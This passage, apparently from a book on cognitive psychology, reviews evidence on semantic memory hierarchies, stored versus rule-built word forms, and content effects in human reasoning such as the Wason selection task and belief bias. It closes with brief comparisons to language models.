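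Rogers and McClelland (2003) point out in *Semantic Cognition* that the tree also makes new knowledge easy to apply. A new fact about fish can be added with one link and then applies to every fish. Linking a newly discovered fish to the category is likewise enough for it to inherit everything already known about fish in general.

Quillian and his colleagues recommended the semantic net both as a way to store facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory in *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a report on a later version of the model. These two proposals need different evidence. A computer's users can measure whether the tree saves storage, but nobody had measured what resources a brain needs to keep one more fact. In *A Simulation Program and Theory of Language*, Quillian (1969) thanked the psychologist Allan Collins, who was trying to test whether the program was valid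 as psychology.

### Canaries and chickens

In their 1969 test, Collins and Quillian assumed that moving up a category link takes time, so people should take longer to confirm a sentence when the search has to cross more links. This slowing is called the distance effect. People read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false. They took about 1.31 seconds to confirm that a canary can sing, 1.38 seconds that it can fly and 1.47 seconds that it has skin.

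Sentences about category membership, such as "A canary is an animal", showed a similar increase. Baylor University gives the increase as about 75 milliseconds per level for both kinds of sentence. At that rate, if questions about all 11 properties of a species were equally common, someone with the economical memory in the invented example would take an average of about 95 milliseconds per question to move up the tree, but would store 82 fewer property links.

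One weakness of the experiment was that people may talk and think about canaries singing far more often than about canaries having skin, and a fact that comes up often may be quick to retrieve wherever it is stored. In 1972, Carol Conrad asked people to describe a range of things and counted how often they mentioned each property. The properties that Collins and Quillian had placed directly on a noun tended to be mentioned most. When Conrad varied frequency and level separately, response times depended mainly on how strongly people associated the property with the noun, and much less on its supposed height in the tree.

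Typicality was another problem for Quillian's tree. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a chicken is a bird, although both are one link below bird. Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith found in 1973 that people are also quicker to confirm that a chicken is an animal than that it is a bird. In the tree, the only path from chicken to animal runs through bird, so confirming that a chicken is an animal should take at least as long as confirming that it is a bird.

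Smith, Shoben and Rips proposed a different kind of memory, in which each category has its own list of features. To decide whether a chicken is an animal, a person compares the two lists. Animals share few features, and a chicken obviously has them, so the answer comes quickly. Deciding whether a chicken is a bird takes longer, because a chicken is less like a typical bird. On this account, the hierarchy is implicit in the features and doesn't need to be stored as links in memory.

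Collins and Elizabeth Loftus defended the network in 1975, arguing that Conrad had tested a stronger version of economy than the theory required. Under the strong version, a person who knows that robins fly would have to erase that fact after learning that birds fly. The weaker version only requires that people can infer a fact they have not stored. Collins and Loftus also let links differ in strength and allowed shortcuts between distant nodes, such as a direct link from chicken to animal.

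These changes make the theory more plausible, but they remove the prediction that had made it testable, because a theorist can now adjust the links after each experiment, much as defenders of transformations could adjust their operation times. The weaker version also leaves open how much people store redundantly, which the 1969 experiment had seemed to show.

People also don't always infer properties by inheritance, as the tree requires. Steven Sloman told people that all members of a category had an unfamiliar property, then asked how likely a smaller category within it was to have the property too. If people reasoned by inheritance, they would always be certain that it did. Sloman's 1998 paper, subtitled "The Myth of Inheritance Hierarchies", reported that ratings depended on how similar the two categories were, even among people who agreed that one included the other. For example, a property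 of all animals can seem more likely to hold for mammals than for reptiles. Similarity mattered much less when he stated the inclusion outright, as in "All reptiles are animals".

Sloman's subjects were judging properties they had just heard about, so his results are weak evidence about how people retrieve facts they have known for years. But automatic inheritance was one of the tree's main attractions, and his subjects evidently needed to be reminded that one category included the other before they used that fact consistently. Even chains of category membership can fail. James Hampton found that people may accept that car seats are chairs and that chairs are furniture, but deny that car seats are furniture.

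### Losing canaries before animals

The pattern of memory loss in semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things, seems at first to support the tree. In the 1970s Elizabeth Warrington found that patients with the disease lost specific knowledge before general knowledge. They might confirm that a canary has skin but no longer know that it can sing, or say that a picture showed an animal but be unable to name the species.

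The tree doesn't explain this as easily as it appears to. In the 1969 model, a search for "has skin" starts at canary, so damage around the canary node should block access to "has skin" as well as "can sing". Warrington suggested instead that people activate the most general categories first. This explains the patients' deficits but reverses the prediction about response times. If the search starts at animal, healthy people should confirm that a canary has skin faster than they confirm that it can sing, but Collins and Quillian had found the opposite.

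Rogers and McClelland explain the losses with a network that contains no tree. It has input units for particular things, output units for names and properties, and layers of simple processing units between them. Experience gradually adjusts the connections. Things with many properties in common come to produce similar patterns of activity, so a new animal whose pattern resembles those of familiar animals will also activate "has skin". If damage blurs the patterns, small differences between species disappear before the large difference between animals and plants. The earliest model of this kind that Rogers and McClelland know of was published by Geoffrey Hinton in 1981.

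In a memory like this, the same connections contribute to "has skin" for canaries, cats and salmon, so one can't count how many times the network stores that fact. The network is neither Quillian's tree nor a full table, but it can still make inferences that look like inheritance. The orderly pattern in which patients lose knowledge is therefore weak evidence that they once had a tree that stored each fact once, at the appropriate node.

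### Teaching people an invented hierarchy

Familiar animals make poor test material because researchers do not control what people already know about them. Someone may have memorised that whales are mammals but never heard that shrews are. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic (2012) avoided this problem by teaching students invented four-level hierarchies. They expected the distance effect to appear under at least some conditions without the influence of familiarity.

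In the first experiment, 24 students studied ten kinds of coloured shape. In one version, all dotted shapes were green, all green shapes were large and all large shapes appeared on the left. Nobody told the students that the features formed a hierarchy. The students then judged sentences such as "All dotted things are green", which is one step up the hierarchy, and "All dotted things are left", which is three steps up.

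The number of steps made no reliable difference to how long people took, but they were slower when the first term covered more shapes. For one-step sentences, the average time rose from 2.2 seconds for the narrowest groups to 2.7 seconds for the widest. One would expect this if students recalled examples and checked them, since there were four times as many large shapes on the left as dotted ones. By a simple count, remembering ten shapes with four features each takes 40 entries, while a pair of trees covering the same shapes needs only 20 links.

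The second experiment used drawings of bugs with made-up category names. Body shape alone defined the highest categories, and lower categories added a pattern, an arrangement of legs and a colour. A ZIM, for instance, was a rounded, brown, spotted bug with two legs. Students learned to name the bugs at every level, some starting with the lowest categories and others with the highest. Of 33 students, 23 learned the material well enough for their times to be useful.

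Their results reversed the distance effect, with the three-step sentences fastest. Murphy and colleagues suggest that students compared features. Students could confirm that every ZIM belonged to the highest category by checking only that ZIMs were rounded, but they had to check shape, pattern and legs to confirm that ZIMs belonged to the category just above them.

In the third experiment, twenty students saw the tree itself instead of bugs, with the category names in boxes, and redrew it from memory until every name was in place. Three-step sentences were again the fastest, even though people who have just memorised a diagram of a hierarchy would seem especially likely to answer by moving through it. The researchers suspect that students instead recalled which half of the diagram a name was in, since the two highest categories headed the left and right halves, but they had no separate test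 of this.

They also worried that their names or their test might be flawed, so in the fourth experiment they kept both and changed only the learning. Twenty-two students, who saw no bugs or diagram, memorised 16 sentences of the form "All PIMs are BOTs", each linking one category to the next level up. This time there was a large distance effect. Average times for true sentences were 3.3, 5.3 and 6.9 seconds for one, two and three steps, with accuracies of .87, .67 and .69.

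One-step sentences had an advantage because students had memorised them word for word. Comparing two-step with three-step sentences is a better test, because students had to infer the answer to both. The third step still added about 1.6 seconds, a reliable difference. The table gives average times in seconds for true sentences that began with one of the lowest categories.

| What students learned | Order of learning | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
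|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | mixed | 2.20 | 2.39 | 2.38 |
| Categories of bugs | lowest first | 3.47 | 3.34 | 2.91 |
| Categories of bugs | highest first | 4.24 | 4.39 | 3.21 |
| Tree diagram | lowest first | 4.87 | 5.76 | 3.81 |
| Tree diagram | highest first | 5.71 | 4.64 | 3.69 |
| Separate sentences | lowest first | 3.15 | 4.95 | 6.90 |
| Separate sentences | highest first | 3.36 | 5.60 | 6.97 |

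Every three-step sentence ends with one of the highest categories, so an advantage for those categories could hide a distance effect in the second and third experiments. Comparing one step with two avoids this problem, and the results show little sign of the steady slowing that the tree model predicts. Of the four groups who learned bugs or a diagram, one took 0.9 seconds longer over two steps than over one, another was 1.1 seconds faster, and two showed little difference.

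Students who saw the diagram answered three-step questions in a little under four seconds, while those who memorised sentences took almost seven. Inference along links was possible but slower, and students who had another way of answering seem to have used it.

The experiments are limited because the students knew almost nothing about their categories and had learned them shortly before the test, whereas people learn about animals over years. Murphy and colleagues accept that longer learning might change the results, but they expect practice to even out the differences rather than produce a distance effect. The evidence also concerns storage and retrieval in combination because, as John Anderson had argued, response times cannot test a representation separately from the process that uses it. The fourth experiment reduces this problem by showing the response times when people almost certainly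 have only linked pairs in memory.

### Muffelets and killer whales

Still, people do not store every fact they can state. Murphy and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a friend with a new kind of dog, a muffelet. A person who knows nothing else about muffelets will assume that they have four legs, breathe and probably bark. The person has no stored list of muffelet features yet, so they must have inferred these facts from what they know about dogs.

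People may have to infer facts about familiar animals too. Most people have seen many squirrels without ever noticing one breathe, so their confidence that squirrels breathe probably comes from knowing that squirrels are mammals. But someone who works with killer whales may well have stored the fact that they breathe air. The same person could infer that robins breathe and retrieve from memory the fact that killer whales do. A theory of memory for facts has to allow both inference and retrieval. A single economical tree describes the possible inferences but doesn't show which ones people make.

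Redundant storage is useful when memory is plentiful and time is short. Gordon Logan developed this idea in a theory of skill in 1988. He had people check sums that combine letters and numbers, such as A + 2 = C. At first they counted through the alphabet, so they took longer when the number was larger, just as the loop machine takes longer when n is larger. After enough practice on the same sums, the number added made little difference, which suggests people were now recalling the answers. They still had to count for sums they had not practised.

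Logan's subjects kept the procedure after they acquired the table of answers, so practice gave them a second way to reach the same answers. A psychologist who tested them only on the first day would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how they reached those answers on the last day.

### Storing regular words

English speakers face a similar choice with words. They can form "walked" from "walk" by a rule, but they have also heard "walked" thousands of times. Ronald Langacker argued in 1987 that linguists had wrongly treated a rule and a list as mutually exclusive, a mistake he called the "rule/list fallacy". A child first learns some plurals as whole words, then notices what they have in common and extracts a pattern. There is no reason for the child to then forget the words the pattern came from. Collins and Loftus had made much the same point about robins and flying.

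Ray Jackendoff showed in 1975 how a grammar could record regularities without removing the regular words from its dictionary. His dictionary lists both "decide" and "decision" in full, and a redundancy rule describes how such pairs are related. When measuring the grammar's complexity, he counts only the information in an entry that the rule doesn't predict. If "decision" takes 40 bits to write out and the rule predicts 30 of them from "decide", the word adds 10 bits to the grammar's complexity, although it still takes up 40 bits in the dictionary.

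Jackendoff wanted full entries partly because of words like "retribution", which has the form of a noun derived from a verb, although English has no verb "retribute". A dictionary that stores only verbs and derives the nouns would have to contain "retribute" to produce "retribution". With full entries, the redundancy rule can apply to the familiar structure of "retribution" without a verb to derive it from. His measure still favours regularity, but the shortest description by that measure is no longer necessarily the smallest store.

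Experiments on word frequency suggest that people store some regular forms whole. If speakers always build "walked" from "walk" and "-ed", the time they take to recognise it should depend on how common the verb is in all its forms, not on how common "walked" itself is. Researchers can therefore compare regular forms whose stems are equally common but which differ in their own frequency. If people recognise the more common form faster, this suggests that they have stored it whole.

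In 1997, Harald Baayen, Ton Dijkstra and Robert Schreuder tested how quickly people recognise Dutch plurals. Some regular plurals, such as the word for "clouds", are more common than their singulars. People recognised common plurals faster than rare plurals of equally common nouns, even though both follow the same rule. The researchers proposed that readers look up the whole word and analyse its parts at the same time, and whichever process finishes first determines the response.

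Maria Alegre and Peter Gordon reported in 1999 that the frequency of a regular form in English affected recognition only above about six occurrences per million words. Below that, the frequency of the whole family of forms was the better predictor. This suggests that people store the regular forms they meet most often and build the rest. The threshold is an approximate estimate from particular experiments, because rare words have less reliable frequency counts and weaker effects.

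People seem to store even some phrases whole. In 2010, Inbal Arnon and Neal Snider showed people four-word phrases and asked whether each was possible in English. People responded faster to common phrases such as "don't have to worry" than to less common ones such as "don't have to wait", even though the researchers had matched the phrases for the frequency of their words and shorter parts. The effect extended beyond very common phrases, which counts against the idea that fixed expressions are the only phrases people store whole.

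However, a frequency effect is only indirect evidence of a stored item. Repetition might strengthen the connection between "have to" and "worry", or make a rule faster to apply to a particular verb, without creating a separate record of the result. Baayen, Peter Hendrix and Michael Ramscar demonstrated this possibility in 2013 with a model that learned associations between written cues and meanings. The model produced phrase-frequency effects although it contained no representations of whole phrases. Arnon and Snider's results therefore show that experience with a phrase leaves a lasting trace, but not that the trace is a four-word entry in a mental dictionary.

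### Examples that interfere with a rule

Frequency effects don't show whether people still rely on examples when they have a rule that works. Scott Allen and Lee Brooks tested this in 1991 with drawings of imaginary animals that were either "builders" or "diggers". They told people that an animal was a builder if it had at least two of three given features, and otherwise a digger. This rule was enough to classify every animal, so nobody needed to remember any of them.

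People practised on a small set of animals and then classified new ones. Some of the new animals closely resembled a practice animal in the same category. Others closely resembled a practice animal but belonged in the opposite category because a single feature had been changed. The rule applied equally well to both kinds, but people were slower and made more mistakes on the second, so their memories of the practice animals were affecting how they classified new ones.

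In 2010, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues found that similarity to earlier examples can influence how people apply a rule even when they have strong reasons to ignore it. This counts against the objection that people used remembered animals only as a shortcut through a fairly laborious procedure. Hahn's subjects may still have followed the rule, with similar examples merely interfering. But the short rule alone would not have predicted these errors, even though it correctly described most of the answers and, as people's own reports would confirm, they knew it and were trying to use it.

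In 2025, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues applied the same comparison to the open language model GPT-J. They gave it made-up adjectives and examined whether it turned them into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". For adjectives whose endings nearly always take the same suffix, a rule-based model and a model based on similarity to stored examples predicted GPT-J's choices about equally well. For adjectives whose endings allow both suffixes, the similarity-based model made better predictions. The regular cases, where an economical rule looks most convincing, were therefore the least informative about how GPT-J made its choices.

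### What rules are still for

In Steven Pinker's "words and rules" theory, speakers store irregular forms such as "sang", while a rule can add "-ed" to any verb for which memory supplies no past tense. Regular forms may also be stored, but they don't have to be. In support, Sandeep Prasada, Pinker and William Snyder found in 1990 that people produced common irregular past tenses faster than rare ones, but that frequency made little difference for regular past tenses.

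The main argument for the rule is that people can form past tenses when memory is of little help. English speakers readily add "-ed" to a verb that resembles no verb they know. They also say that a baseball batter "flied out", not "flew out", because this verb comes from the noun "fly" and so doesn't take the ordinary past tense of "to fly". A list of familiar forms would not produce "flied", and similarity to other verbs would favour "flew".

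This is good evidence that speakers can do more than look words up or copy the nearest match, though connectionist modellers have argued that a network can learn a default from the right mixture of sounds and meanings. But it is not evidence that speakers compute "walked" each time they say it. Pinker's theory is consistent with the threshold that Alegre and Gordon found, because a speaker who has the rule may also store any number of regular forms.

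With his Tolerance Principle, Charles Yang again uses economy to explain which rules children adopt, but he measures it in time, whereas grammarians had counted symbols. Suppose a child knows N words to which a rule might apply, and e of them are exceptions. Yang assumes that a speaker checks the exceptions one by one, in order of frequency, before applying the rule. A regular word then takes e steps. Without the rule, the speaker has to search a list of all N words.

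To compare the costs, Yang uses Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. If reaching the word at rank i takes i steps, the average search through all N words takes

N / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

steps, which is approximately N / ln N. The rule saves time only if the number of exceptions is small enough, and Yang's condition for a productive rule is

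e ≤ N / ln N.

With nine words, a rule can tolerate four exceptions. With 1,000 it can tolerate 144. The imaginary -ed rule with 150 exceptions therefore narrowly fails, although by description length it would have been worth stating with more than four times as many. (The margin is too small to mean much. N / ln N is an approximation, and adding up the steps exactly under Yang's assumptions makes the rule with 150 exceptions very slightly faster than the list.)

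Kathryn Schuler, Yang and Elissa Newport tested the principle in 2016 with an artificial language of nine nouns. Children usually extended the regular plural ending to new nouns when five nouns took it and four were exceptions, but did not when three took it and six were exceptions. Adults instead used the endings roughly in proportion to how often they had heard them.

This result is striking for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but it supports the threshold more than the procedure behind it. If speakers checked every exception before applying the rule, all regular forms would take equally long to produce, and none would be faster than the rarest irregular form. That is hard to reconcile with the frequency effects in common regular words. Children might still use something close to Yang's threshold to decide whether a pattern is productive, even if adults use a different procedure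 to produce familiar words.

In *Productivity and Reuse in Language* (2015), Timothy O'Donnell describes a model in which the learner has to work out how much to store. The model can store whole words, single suffixes or partly assembled pieces of any size. Storing a large piece saves assembly steps each time the speaker reuses it, but large pieces apply in fewer situations than small ones, which can form many new words. The model uses probability theory to find the set of pieces that best balances these advantages for the language it has encountered.

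A suffix that appears on many different and often rare words, such as "-ness", is worth storing separately, because the learner will probably need it for new words. The "-th" in "warmth" appears on only a few, mostly familiar words, so it is better to store those words whole. The learner may also store a frequent combination whole, even if its parts are stored separately. In O'Donnell's comparisons, this model matched the productivity of English suffixes better than models that always stored whole forms, always assembled them from the smallest parts, or kept every possible piece.

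In O'Donnell's model, redundant storage can be economical, provided that economy includes the work of assembling words as well as the memory they occupy. Given certain assumptions about the language and the value of reuse, the model describes which pieces a learner should store, but not how a brain would search for them. Because a different weighting of storage and assembly could favour a different set of pieces, the word frequencies that the model starts from are poor evidence for the weighting it uses. Better evidence comes from cases it was not fitted to, such as which suffixes speakers are willing to attach to a word they have just heard.

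## Content effects in reasoning and the case for general rules

Formal logic describes an enormous range of arguments with very few rules, whereas a list of good arguments sorted by subject would never end. One rule, modus ponens, lets anyone who accepts "if P then Q" and "P" conclude "Q", whether P and Q concern playing cards or kidney disease. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and about a dozen such rules are enough to derive every valid argument in an introductory logic textbook.

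Some psychologists, including Jean Piaget, thought that people reason by general rules. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) describes this view as holding that people represent a problem abstractly and apply general rules to its logical structure, whatever the problem is about. Two problems with the same structure should then be equally easy, but reasoning performance often changes when only the subject matter does. This change is called a content effect.

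### Wason's four cards

Peter Wason devised the best-known test of content effects, the selection task, in 1966. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with four cards that show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The task is to pick the cards one needs to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

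The correct choice is D and 7. A rule of the form "if P then Q" is false only if P occurs without Q, so only cards that could have P without Q are worth turning over. The D (P) might have a number other than 3 on its back, and the 7 (not-Q) might have a D. The F can't break the rule, because the rule covers only cards with a D. The 3 can't break it either, because a D on its back would fit the rule and any other letter would be irrelevant.

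Most people choose the D, and many add the 3, but few choose the 7. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that under 10% of people choose the correct pair. Lampinen and colleagues note that even academic mathematicians have scored below 50% on arbitrary rules like this one.

In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students to imagine they were police officers looking for underage drinkers. The cards now stood for four people: one drinking beer, one drinking Coke, one aged 22 and one aged 16. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. The correct choice is again P and not-Q, here the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of people chose correctly.

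Realistic content doesn't always help. British subjects had done well with a rule about the postage on sealed envelopes. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Griggs and Cox could not reproduce this result, or an earlier one about travel, with American students. They suspected that realistic content helps only when it reminds people of the correct answer. Florida students knew about drinking laws but had probably never thought about British postal rates.

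### Believable conclusions

Evans and colleagues studied syllogisms, arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. Slightly reworded, two of their examples were:

- No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.
- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes.

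The argument that begins "No cigarettes are cheap" is valid. The other is invalid, because its premises would still be true if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. But most people believe the conclusion of both. The experimenters also built valid and invalid arguments for the conclusion with its terms reversed, "some cigarettes are not addictive", which most people do not believe. The table gives the percentage of answers in which people accepted each kind of argument as valid.

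| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Belief bias is the tendency to accept believable conclusions regardless of the argument. In the first experiment, validity made no difference to how often students accepted believable conclusions, but it made a difference of 38 percentage points for unbelievable ones, so they were not just reporting their beliefs.

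The experimenters excluded several less interesting explanations of belief bias. People often read "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A", but the premises here were of the forms "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which mean the same when A and B are swapped. Some students in the second experiment saw the premises without the surrounding prose passage, and the bias remained. To reduce the chance that students misunderstood the task, the experimenters stressed in the third experiment that they should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage.

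Students' explanations of their answers suggest that logic and belief were competing. Among students in the second experiment who explained their answers to the valid but unbelievable problem, 24 of the 29 who accepted the conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. Some of these explanations may have been rationalisations. In the third experiment, each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Whether they accepted one barely predicted whether they accepted the other, so the students did not divide neatly into logical and illogical people.

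It is less clear why validity matters more when a conclusion is unbelievable. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two possible explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they dislike the conclusion. Or they may misunderstand logical necessity, and so might rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. Under both explanations, people still use logic some of the time.

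### Permissions, bargains and relevance

By the mid-1980s, as Psychology in Action tells it, researchers were looking for knowledge more abstract than particular memories but more concrete than logic. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn schemas, which are small sets of rules for a type of situation. Their permission schema applies whenever one must meet a condition before taking an action:

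1. If one takes the action, one must meet the condition.
2. If one does not take the action, one need not meet the condition.
3. If one meets the condition, one may take the action.
4. If one does not meet the condition, one must not take the action.

The rules that contain "must" apply to someone who takes the action and to someone who has not met the condition, so these are the two cards to turn over. In their most telling experiment, Cheng and Holyoak kept the permission but removed the concrete content, so subjects could not remember the answer from a familiar situation such as drinking in a bar. Subjects checked a regulation that anyone taking "action A" must first satisfy "precondition P", and 61% chose correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about arbitrary cards.

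Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that the relevant rules are narrower still. On her account, humans evolved a procedure for detecting cheats in social contracts, in which a person who takes a benefit must meet a requirement in return. She told people about an imaginary society in which only men with a tattoo were allowed to eat a prized food, cassava root. When the rule was "if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo", most people chose to check the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, which is also the logical answer.

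She then reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root". Logic now requires checking the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava. But a cheat is still a man who eats cassava without a tattoo, and around 70% of people chose the cards that would reveal one. This is the best evidence for her theory, because the content helped people look for cheats without making their choices more logical.

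The evidence that only social contracts help is weaker. Ken Manktelow and David Over found that people also do well with the rule that anyone who clears up spilt blood must wear rubber gloves, though nobody benefits from leaving the gloves off. Supporters of Cosmides's approach added a separate procedure for precautions. They may be right, but a theory that adds a procedure for each new kind of problem people do well on becomes hard to test with selection tasks alone.

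Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto denied that good performance requires any special kind of rule. According to their relevance theory, people work out what a statement implies only as far as the likely benefit justifies the effort, and then choose the cards that bear on those implications. An experimenter should therefore get logical answers on any subject by making the case of P without Q easy and worthwhile to think of.

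Subjects in an experiment published in 1995 learned about a machine that was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6 on the front. It had gone wrong and printed other letters behind some of the 6s. The manager repaired it and announced that if a card had a 6 on the front, it had an E on the back. When asked which cards to turn over to check this, more than half the subjects correctly chose the 6 and the letter other than E. The problem involved no permissions or bargains, so the result shows that people can solve such problems without special rules for either, though it doesn't exclude the possibility that they have such rules.

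### Reasoning from possibilities

Philip Johnson-Laird proposed a more general alternative to logical rules. In his theory, people imagine the possibilities that would make the premises true, called mental models, and accept a conclusion that holds in all of them. When people hear "if there is a D, there is a 3", they usually begin by imagining a card that has both and leave the other possibilities vague. They tend to choose the D and the 3 because those are the only things in the model.

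Johnson-Laird's strongest evidence comes from problems that nearly everyone gets wrong. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- It contains a king or an ace, or both.
- It contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- It contains a jack or a ten, or both.

In experiments by Yevgeniya Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird, nearly everyone said that the hand could contain an ace. It cannot, because only one of the statements about the hand is true, and an ace would make two of them true. The theory of mental models predicts this mistake because it assumes that people represent what makes each statement true but not that the others must then be false.

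A person who correctly applied valid rules to the whole problem would not make this mistake. Belief bias also fits the theory. People may stop searching once they find a model in which a believable conclusion is true, while an unbelievable conclusion gives them a reason to look for a counterexample. But the theory needs a separate account of which possibilities people think of and when they stop looking, and most of the predictions about content come from that account.

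### What remains of mental logic

Lance Rips and Martin Braine defended general rules by proposing that people have fewer of them than a logic textbook contains. In Rips's theory, modus ponens is a basic inference, but to get from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", one must suppose P, derive Q, notice the contradiction and reject P. The selection task doesn't provide a conclusion that would prompt people to try this, so those who have only the basic rules should often miss the 7. On this account, the low success rate is evidence of which rules people have and when they use them.

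There is also direct evidence that people reason with general rules. In 1984, Braine, Brian Reiser and Barbara Rumain gave people short arguments about letters on an imaginary blackboard. The number of steps in each argument, weighted by the difficulty of the rules involved, closely predicted how hard people found it. But the researchers had to estimate the weights from people's ratings, which gave them some of the same freedom to adjust their predictions that weakened the counting of grammatical transformations. Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Richard Nisbett argued in 1992 that modus ponens passes a more direct test, since people apply it about as accurately to unfamiliar and abstract material as to familiar material.

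But Ruth Byrne had shown in 1989 that people do not always draw even modus ponens inferences. When participants were told that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one, 96% concluded that she would study late. When Byrne added that the student will study late in the library if it stays open, only 38% did.

Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen explain such results by separating reasoning towards an interpretation from reasoning within one. The student's friends would ordinarily take the rule about essays to mean that she will study late unless something prevents her, and mentioning the opening hours brings a possible obstacle to mind. Withholding the conclusion is then correct under general rules, though not those of classical logic. In classical logic, a valid argument stays valid when one adds premises, whereas the logic that Stenning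 and van Lambalgen use allows a reasoner to withdraw a conclusion in light of new information.

They found support for this approach by talking people through the selection task. Some people wondered whether a rule about cards could have exceptions. Others were unsure whether to decide about the second card before or after seeing the back of the first. A drinking law causes less confusion, because a police officer can check each drinker separately and an under-age drinker breaks the law without making it false. The two tasks look alike in logical notation, but people may reasonably understand them as different problems.

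*The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning* (Revlin, Leirer and colleagues, 1980) is an older precedent for this defence. It found that rational rules could explain 80% of students' decisions when the students' own readings of the premises were taken into account. However, a theorist can excuse any wrong answer by inventing a reading under which it is right. John Anderson's argument about mental imagery concerned the same trade-off between a representation and the process that uses it. The defence therefore depends on finding out how people read a problem without relying on the answer that the reading is supposed to explain.

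The simplest version of this defence explains only some of the results of the syllogism experiments. It holds that people follow classical rules but add their own beliefs to the premises. They would then accept the invalid argument about cigarettes because they already believe its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes. But in classical logic, added beliefs cannot make a valid argument invalid, so this version does not explain why students in the first experiment accepted fewer than half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. To explain that result, a defender of classical rules must say that disbelief stops people from completing the derivation, or that belief affects the answer in some way outside the rules.

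Content effects therefore show that general rules, applied to the words of a problem, are not sufficient to explain how people reason, though people may still have such rules and use them among other things. Allen and Brooks's subjects knew a rule for classifying imaginary animals but were still influenced by remembered examples. Nor does the effect of validity on people's judgements prove that they use logical rules, because someone who searches for counterexamples in mental models would also be sensitive to validity.

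### Which card is most informative

Choosing the D and the 3 is a mistake only if the subject's aim is to find a case that would make the rule false. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people treat the four cards as a sample from a larger world and choose the cards from which they expect to learn most. The analysis compares two hypotheses. Under dependence, Q always accompanies P. Under independence, Q is equally common with and without P. A person who considers the hypotheses equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, according to the formula

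I = −Σ p(H) log₂ p(H),

where p(H) is the probability of each hypothesis. Turning over a card changes these probabilities. The expected information gain from the card is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty afterwards, with each possible hidden face weighted by its probability.

Suppose that one card in ten is a case of P, and that Q occurs on one in ten of the cards without P. The P card is certain to have Q on its back if dependence is true, and has a one in ten chance of it if independence is true, so the overall probability of Q is 0.55. Finding Q makes dependence ten times as likely as independence, which leaves 0.44 bits of uncertainty. Finding anything else rules out dependence and leaves no uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 bits, so the expected gain is 0.76 bits. The table shows the same calculation for the other cards, and for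 a world in which both rates are one in two.

| Card | Gain in bits, both rates 0.1 | Gain in bits, both rates 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Q | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| not-Q | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| not-P | 0 | 0 |

When P and Q are rare, the best two cards are P and Q, the usual "wrong" answer. When they are common, the best two are P and not-Q, the answer Wason considered correct. Oaksford and Chater argued that people assume P and Q are rare because most things we make rules about are rare. For example, it makes little sense to test whether ravens are black by checking everything that isn't black to see if it's a raven. In the earlier experiments they pooled, people chose P 89% of the time, Q 62%, not-Q 25% and not-P 16%, the same order as in the column for rare cards.

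This analysis is almost as compact as logic and a much better description of what people do. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues extend it to syllogisms in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* They point out that if logic deals in probabilities, we need not treat logic and belief as opposites.

But the formula does not show how people choose cards. In Marr's terms, it is a computational theory, and many procedures could carry it out. One candidate, which needs no probabilities, is matching bias. Jonathan Evans proposed that people tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, even when it negates them. For "if there is a D, there is a 3", those cards are D and 3, the same ones that information gain favors when Ds and 3s are rare.

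A negative rule such as "if there is a D, there is not a 3" does not separate matching from information gain, because both predict what people tend to choose, the D and the 3, which is also the logically correct choice. Information gain predicts it because most cards do not have a 3, so Q is now common, and turning over the 3, the only not-Q card, gives more information than turning over the 7. A better test is to change how common P and Q are without changing the words. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues did this in 1999 and found little sign of the predicted changes, although Oaksford and others have found them with different procedures. Even clear evidence of these changes would not show whether people estimate information or have simply learned that rare things are worth checking.

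### Logic and belief inside language models

Researchers can alter one internal state of a language model and see whether its answer changes, which they cannot easily do with a person. Lampinen and colleagues first compared people with models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, on newly written problems. Both were more accurate on syllogisms when belief agreed with logic. On the selection task, people and most of the models did better with realistic rules, though for two models the advantage was only marginally significant. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no reliable effect on the accuracy of people or models.

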